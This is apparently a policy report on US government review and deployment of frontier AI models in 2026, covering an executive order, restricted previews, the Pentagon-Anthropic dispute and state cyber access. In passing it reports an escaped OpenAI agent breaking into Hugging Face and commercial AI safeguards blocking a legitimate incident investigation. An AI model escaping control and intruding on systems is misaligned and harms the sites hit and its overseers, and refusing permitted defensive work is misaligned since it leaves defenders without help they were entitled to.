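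Trump's order kept both of these weaknesses and changed who decides. Under section 3, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, while the parent agency of CAISI, a civilian body, is only consulted. The order also links testing to distribution by letting officials examine a model and help choose its first users under the same framework. In practice, CAISI has kept much of the hands-on work, including the summer tests of GPT-5.6.

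### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official announced on 3 August that the framework had been finished by the deadline. White House staff went through it the next day with a larger group of companies. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

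Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described the meetings to Axios. By their account, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

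At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final release. Testing a near-final model makes sense because further training and new safeguards can change how it behaves. But testers would then find any serious problem just before launch, when a delay hurts the developer most.

The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release, which limits how much a review can achieve. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, carefully vetting a closed model's first users protects defenders' head start for only those few months. After that, anyone can run an equivalent open model that was never reviewed.

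The White House has given little reason for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked, an official replied that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some of the contents probably deserve protection, since details of how the government stores an unreleased model would help a spy. The criteria for trusted partners and the timetable for a decision seem less useful to an attacker.

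In September Axios reported that officials had not let even the people at the August meeting scan or photograph the framework's text, so companies were essentially working from memory. They still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models the framework covered. One source summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model caused before its release, a gap that drew attention after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

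The framework's text was still private in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have come out by early December.

### GPT-5.6, the first model to go through review

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The day before the request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and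 approved it.

Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI, however, judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, Roytburg and Nolan reported, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its risk framework. Officials therefore stepped in at a risk level below OpenAI's most serious category.

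The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Altman wrote on social media that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's announcement described the government's role in milder terms, calling the first users trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

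OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and the government gave feedback, an arrangement somewhere between sharing the names and needing approval for them. Nobody has reported officials rejecting a name, or OpenAI admitting a customer over their objection, so the public can't tell who made the final decision. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not disclose which organisations were on the list or what kinds they were.

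OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it as a precedent, arguing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and from partners abroad. The objection has some merit, since a restriction meant to help defenders also kept the model from every defender outside the first 20 or so companies. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in objecting, because it earns more from a wide launch.

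CAISI carried out further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions, Axios reported. The restriction ended in time for a public launch on 9 July. The stages followed the sequence in the order, although the framework did not yet exist:

| Stage | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 30 days | About a month of previews and meetings |
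| Trusted partners only | No length given | 13 days |
| Public release | No date or condition | 9 July |

On the day of the launch, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026). He did not say what they were, and OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider release, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the review made the model. Altman approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

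### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denies that OpenAI needed its consent. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, citing the clause on licensing and describing all tests and meetings as voluntary. But Smillie wrote that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership.

Critics from both political camps think the official's description is false. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, argued when Trump signed the order that it created an involuntary preapproval regime. By 26 June, he considered that analysis proven correct, as he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning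 think tank, made the case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argued that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had that example in mind when it agreed to the limited preview two weeks later.

The timing is consistent with OpenAI having acted out of fear, but doesn't prove it. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. A company might also cooperate to share the blame if something goes wrong, or to keep the goodwill of a large customer. hightechir's essay on the order, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes incentives that work without any threat. Developers have to engage with the government to learn whether the classified benchmark covers their models, and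 those that take part get a say in who the trusted partners are. The essay also cites a Council on Foreign Relations prediction that the leading companies would join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

The administration is right about the law, since no statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait and section 3 could not have created such a requirement. But the critics more accurately describe what happened in June, when a government directive had just taken away one company's use of its best models and another company held back a finished product until officials were satisfied. "Informal licensing" seems a fair description of that period. Whether it still fits depends on how officials treat a developer that declines a review, and no such case is public.

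An informal system also lacks protections that formal ones normally have. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. AI developers had none of these protections in June, and the August framework gives them no public standard to cite. Senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

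### Officials as judges of who gets ahead

The choice of trusted partners matters commercially, as Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members did. Officials who help choose the partners can give a company an advantage over its competitors or withhold one.

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and the think tank is a political opponent of the administration. The earliest users of GPT-5.6 had an advantage for only 13 days, which is too short to remake an industry. But the list of early recipients is secret, so nobody outside can check whether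 the companies on it protect many people or just have good connections. The order allows a longer partner-only stage, which would make the choice of recipients matter more.

The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a remedy that would leave the final decisions with the government. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

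Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would give excluded organisations a basis for challenging their exclusion. The proposal for outside assessors is less convincing as a check on the NSA. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they would examine. They would also lengthen a process that Altman and other developers want to be quick.

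### Gaps in coverage and money

If developers really can refuse, the order risks being too weak instead. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service warned on 9 July that gaps could open if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The August framework has done little to close these gaps. It excludes open models, and people briefed on it told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it.

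The length of the review is the hardest of these problems to fix. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, and a model takes only hours or days to attack the cyber ranges that AISI uses. But AISI spent five months building its hardest range, so government testers who find an unfamiliar capability during a review probably won't have time to design a new test for it. Access earlier in development would help, but officials asked companies for near-final versions.

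Participation has risks for the companies too. The Congressional Research Service expects them to cooperate more closely with agencies on security, but also to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break it. Storing these details in federal systems makes those systems more attractive to spies and criminals, which is presumably why the order requires rules on insider risk and the framework calls for access logs.

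The order came with no new money, so agencies have to carry it out from existing appropriations. The Research Service could not tell how they would pay for the wider range of security tools promised to state and local governments. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the order's clearinghouse, which is to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. It was also unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark, and with what resources. An underfunded review could delay a release and still reveal little about the model.

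### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In September the administration also responded to a run of safety failures at the AI companies, again with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

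The Accord's signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft took part in the August framework but did not sign the Accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as evidence that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future laws or regulations, which leaves room for binding rules.

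A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for the Accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the end of January 2027.

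The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed what each company then agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assign some of its own staff to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
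| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum in-house standards to those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent board members to meet and check compliance |

The companies can meet most of these deadlines without showing that their models are safe. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board meeting is only a goal. The controls could still be useful, depending on the standards the companies adopt in January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

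That purpose concerns models that act outside their instructions, as the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face, while pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with what people could do with a model's hacking skills. None of the five commitments covers the choice of trusted partners, so a water utility or security firm that wants early access to a covered frontier model still has no published federal standard to meet.

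## Getting the models into federal agencies

Federal agencies buy the same general frontier models that companies sell to private customers, and use them for everyday work such as drafting, searching and coding. They can buy these models through standard contracts and under published security rules. Their security teams also seek restricted cyber models, which companies supply only to approved users, to find flaws in software and networks. Agencies had no comparable contracts or rules for restricted models when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon made access harder to arrange.

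### General models for everyday work

Before an agency puts its data into a cloud service, it needs evidence that the service is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the GSA runs, lets agencies share that evidence instead of each collecting its own. The company documents its controls, such as how it encrypts data, checks sign-ins and installs patches, and an independent assessor usually tests them. Once the service is authorised, any agency can reuse the results, but its own officials must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP covers the security of the service around a model. It does not measure the model's hacking ability, which pre-release review does, or how often its answers are wrong.

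A new model can reach agencies quickly if the company already has an authorised product to put it in. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had added GPT-5.6 to its FedRAMP-authorised ChatGPT Enterprise service by 4 August, less than four weeks after the public launch. One of these models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier.

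The next step is the contract. On 10 September the GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI. Its main terms appear in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026):

| Item | Terms for federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Licence | Free, instead of $15 per user per month |
| Usage | Half price, with no minimum commitment |
| Duration | 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Daybreak Blue | Approval for every verified government body, at half the commercial price |
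| Daybreak Red | On request, at the full commercial price |
| Support | Usage estimates, spending controls, onboarding, webinars and a training academy |

For an agency with 10,000 users, the free licences are worth $1.8 million a year at the list price. Its actual bill depends on how much those people use the models. OpenAI's 2025 federal offer cost each agency $1 for the year, so agencies that use the models heavily may now pay more than before. Agencies will also have built software and habits around the product by the end of 2028, when OpenAI can charge more.

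With the approval for Daybreak Blue, government security teams don't have to apply separately, but a federal team that wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra to write exploits must still request Red.

OpenAI runs the service and does not train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers enter. Civilian agencies apply their own rules under a 2025 OMB memorandum, M-25-21, which requires them to publish inventories of their AI uses and to test and monitor the uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

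More than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under earlier agreements. OpenAI says the CDC, the federal public health agency, used it to produce most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, when they had previously taken days or months. It also says 92% of the participating experts reported productivity gains. Neither figure measures how accurate the reviews were.

### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal

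The Defense Department gives its staff general-purpose models through GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. The portal had more than a million users by February, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about 3 million. These figures don't measure how often people return to the portal.

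Adding a second company's model took much longer than updating ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's platform. An OpenAI manager later predicted a launch in early July if the Pentagon had certified the product by then, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

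The certification was for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for cloud security. It lets staff use ChatGPT Mil with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough to need safeguards (Military Times, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined the portal on the same day. Users can now choose a model for each task. The Pentagon's AI office also trains users, and in July it sent an Air Force captain to Hawaii to teach sailors how to build AI agents.

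### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had relied partly on Anthropic's Claude for classified work. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

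In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to include the term "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

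The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling supports removing Claude from Pentagon systems and barring contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but it does not stop civilian agencies from buying it.

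Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Vincent (2026) reported on 21 October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

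The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but the split decision also makes a rehearing plausible.

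Without waiting for a final answer, the Pentagon was poised as of 11 September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also has "red lines". The company runs its models in the cloud, keeps staff with security clearances involved and, in its words, retains "full discretion over our safety stack". It could therefore limit what the military does with a model, and the court accepted a similar fear about Anthropic as reasonable. The contract wording may explain why the two companies were treated differently, since OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and relies on technical controls and existing law to protect its limits.

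### How agencies obtained Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth's determination. Within two weeks, Axios reported, the NSA was using it, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. This use can be reconciled with the determination, because the court case concerned Claude as a part of military systems, where a supplier's refusal could interrupt an operation. If a model fails while the NSA is testing its own networks, the agency mostly loses testing time. It is harder to explain why the military was also widening its use of Anthropic's other tools, as Axios reported, while arguing in court that they threatened national security.

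Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, but in late April the agency was not yet among the more than 40 organisations with access, according to Axios.

The White House sent mixed signals. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, told Cabinet officials in the spring that the administration was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use a modified version of Mythos, but he gave no firm timetable and no list of agencies. Axios reported that by the end of April, officials were working on a way to bring Anthropic back into government.

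Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers in early May, but in June many of them still had neither the model nor instructions for using it. Five people familiar with the matter described their frustration in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). One said that private companies were using such models while agencies faced a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. Trump had told "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using the company's products. A judge had ruled against the government's actions, but the Office of the National Cyber Director had given agencies little guidance on what they could now do.

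In the same article, one of the five said that the National Cyber Director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access, but cautioned that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond. Some information officers were arranging with industry to hear about vulnerabilities sooner and patch them faster, without waiting for the model.

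CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, but the White House had still not set clear limits on how to use it. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA scan other agencies' networks. One trained team could then serve dozens of agencies without each needing its own approval. CPO Magazine, citing anonymous sources who gave few details, reports that a CISA team is already scanning government code in a similar way and has found a "large number" of vulnerabilities.

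CISA was poorly placed to take on much more work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. A source told Axios that Trump associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. By late May, CISA's acting director was planning to hire again. Yet in November the agency was missing from the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

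Neither Anthropic nor the White House has fully explained why agencies got the restricted models in the order they did, so the reasons below are inferences from the reporting.

| Body | Model | Access | Probable reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview | By 19 April | Skilled testing teams and its own arrangements with Anthropic | Axios |
| CISA | Mythos Preview | Around 10 June | Little political support and no place in the first rollout | Defense One |
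| Many civilian agencies | Mythos Preview | Still waiting in June | The dispute with Anthropic and the lack of White House guidance | Defense One |

### How the NSA lost a model and asked for all of them

The NSA started early, but in June some of its analysts learned that they would lose access to the newer Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw the model. The NSA's red teams had reportedly received access through Project Glasswing, so they lost it when Anthropic suspended the programme's partners. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

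Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. That account is less alarming, but it doesn't establish how many systems Mythos got into.

By August the administration had lifted the restrictions, and the NSA wanted "access to all the models," according to its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies involved.

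"Access" could mean using a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The difference matters because a company can switch off its own service, as had just happened to the NSA. A copy on government computers would be harder for the company to withdraw, but also harder for it to monitor for misuse, and the government would have to protect the copy from theft.

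Defense One also reported, citing the *New York Times*, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally under exceptions agreed with Anthropic. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Testing American networks fits Glasswing's rule that partners use the model for defence. Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks could be preparation for spying or attack, so the terms of the exceptions matter, but they are not public.

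### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump tried to speed up adoption on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the military, intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The requirement doesn't apply to other agencies, so NSPM-11 did little for most of the civilian information officers waiting for Mythos.

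The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security and set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most of the work:

| Due in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Write rules for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI |
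| 3 October | Change procurement so that agencies can quickly adopt new models from several companies |
| 3 October | Start a training curriculum for national security staff |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems |

NSPM-11 also changes the bargaining position of AI companies. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or in some other way, that neither a company nor an adversary is able to block the use of a system the military depends on. Any company that hosts its own model has that capability. Agencies could run their own copies, buy from several suppliers or write penalties into contracts, but a contract alone would not keep a model running after a company turned it off.

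The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) alerted contractors to another provision, which requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This includes subcontractors. NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic, but the clause could easily apply to a company that refuses contract terms as Anthropic did. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence, which might allow the NSA to keep using Mythos.

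### Did the promise reach working defenders?

Two months after Trump signed the memorandum, Ondrejka argued in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) that it had not yet solved the problem of access. His main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI system. When the company's security team tried to investigate with commercial AI services, the services' safeguards blocked the work because it involved attack commands and exploit code. The team turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

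Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes AI planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he wants. His example shows that default safeguards can obstruct an urgent investigation. It is weaker evidence about NSPM-11, because the memorandum promises models to national security staff, not to private companies such as Hugging Face. The delays at CISA and the missing instructions for Mythos support his conclusion more directly, but most of these problems date from before the memorandum or just after it, when agencies had had little time to carry it out.

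He also concedes the main objection to looser controls, which is that an intruder can steal a verified defender's credentials and an insider could misuse a model that has no safeguards. He therefore wants Washington to pair access with the planned test range, and to give the range named owners, firm deadlines and power over procurement. Congress may have to fund the range, because NSPM-11 makes it depend on available funds.

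Two later changes addressed part of the criticism. ChatGPT Mil became available on the Pentagon's portal three weeks after the article appeared, and the GSA agreement extended Daybreak Blue to every verified government body. These changes made general models easier to get, but they did less for incident responders who need a model to handle live attack code, because Red still requires a separate request.

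### Overseeing what agencies do with the models

NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service". The privacy group has a point about enforcement. For example, when an agency head makes an exception to the contract rules, the memorandum requires a report to two White House advisers but not to Congress or an independent inspector. It also calls for a classified annex, which the public can't read.

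Contracts are hard to examine too. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Kosiba promised that people at the NSA would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. That rule is useful for a single report or search but difficult to follow when AI agents take thousands of steps. The reviewers also work for the agency whose conduct they are checking.

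OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) made a similar argument about scale, saying that small teams with "paper-era methods" could not keep up with systems that work at machine speed. Over the following year, OpenAI plans to give democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also help them test tools for examining the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what staff entered, what the model produced and which other software it used. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools should work with other companies' models where feasible.

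A reviewer could use such records to check whether an analyst had ignored a warning or a model had relied on outdated information. But the reviewers would be learning their job partly from a company that sells AI to the agencies they oversee. OpenAI acknowledges part of the underlying problem in its principles for national security work, warning that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". The sum is also small next to the $1 billion the company committed soon afterwards to subsidised access, training and other support for front-line cyber defenders. Overseers would be more independent if inspectors were publicly funded and agencies were legally required to keep the records.

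Civilian agencies need oversight for different reasons. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of AI in prior authorisation, where Medicare, the public health insurer, decides whether to cover some treatments before patients receive them. Without safeguards, AI could make a delay or refusal harder for an elderly patient to understand and challenge. The think tank wants agencies to assess such risks, list the systems they use and give people a way to contest decisions. FedRAMP checks security, so it would not catch a secure service that wrongly refuses a patient coverage.

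## Access for state and local governments

The United States has 50 state governments and roughly 90,000 local governments, including school districts and special districts. Each buys its own software and runs its own networks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made offers to these governments, but many have too few security staff to make much use of the offers.

StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reports that 80% of local government respondents to a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A city or county office may have a single IT or security employee who spends the day on routine tasks. Researchers also found that 46% of state governments met a benchmark for mature security practices, compared with 35% of local governments, and attributed the gap partly to the states' larger technology budgets.

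These governments also depend heavily on software that other people write. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that supports state and local security teams, said that most of the newly found flaws affecting them are in commercial and open-source products (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). Because a county can't rewrite Microsoft's code, it has to wait for a patch, then test and install it. Testing and installing it are harder on old systems that the patch might break.

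By Rose's count, disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. Attackers could practically exploit only about 10% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026, or roughly 1,700, but a county still has to work out which of those affect products it uses.

A software maker that uses a model to fix flaws in its products can protect thousands of counties at once, provided they install the patches. A county's own access to a model helps mainly with local work, such as checking custom applications and network settings, reading logs and deciding which patches to install first.

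### What CISA did with section 2(c)

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand federal services that support AI-enabled defensive tools, and "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". This access was intended for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Because of the words "where appropriate", CISA could comply by offering a county an ordinary scanning service and no frontier model.

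Soon after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised access to an AI platform by the end of that week, but only for federal partners, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also said binding directives would follow. On 10 June CISA issued one, BOD 26-04, which ranks repairs by real-world risk, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026).

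CISA directives can't bind states because the agency's authorities "only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official named Butera said, according to AFCEA, an association for military and government technology specialists. CISA "strongly encouraged" states, localities and infrastructure operators to adopt the same measures. A small team could use the ranking method for free to decide what to patch first, but it would still have to install the patches.

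By early December CISA did not appear to have published any route for states or counties to obtain a covered frontier model. The agency was in a poor position to create one, since it had waited until June for its own full access to Mythos Preview, Nextgov/FCW reported. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the agency was still rebuilding after staff cuts and set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities.

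The National Association of Counties was cautious about the order from the start, telling members in *White House Signs Executive Order on Increased Cybersecurity Defense for AI* that it imposed no new requirements on them and "could create new opportunities" for access to federal services and AI tools. Most of the opportunities since then have come from AI companies.

### MS-ISAC after the loss of federal money

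The natural channel for reaching thousands of small governments is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a division of the Center for Internet Security (CIS) that helps its members prevent, respond to and recover from attacks. It had provided free resources and monitoring to 18,000 organisations, including public hospitals, utilities, schools and police forces, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026).

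Those services are no longer free. MS-ISAC introduced paid membership on 23 June 2025, and CISA ended its cooperative agreement with CIS later that year. CISA said it would rely on grants, free tools and direct assistance instead, but the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025. The House advanced a bill to fund the programme through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. By September 2026 Congress had not renewed the programme.

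The smallest governments lose the most from this change. They relied on shared monitoring because they could not afford their own, and they are also the least able to pay a membership fee.

MS-ISAC does offer guidance on adopting AI. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* (2026) ("SLTT" means state, local, tribal and territorial) come with templates, worksheets and sample policies. They cover five kinds of work:

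| Playbook | What a government does with it |
|---|---|
| Readiness | Gathers evidence on whether it is prepared to use AI |
| Governance | Sets up a board to oversee AI, and adopts a policy that fits its rules on procurement, risk and records |
| Risk review | Identifies, assesses, reduces and monitors the risks of each AI project |
| Vendors and procurement | Checks suppliers on transparency, security, legal compliance, accessibility and ethics before signing a contract |
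| Product development | Manages its own AI systems from first idea to retirement, including systems built on open-weight models |

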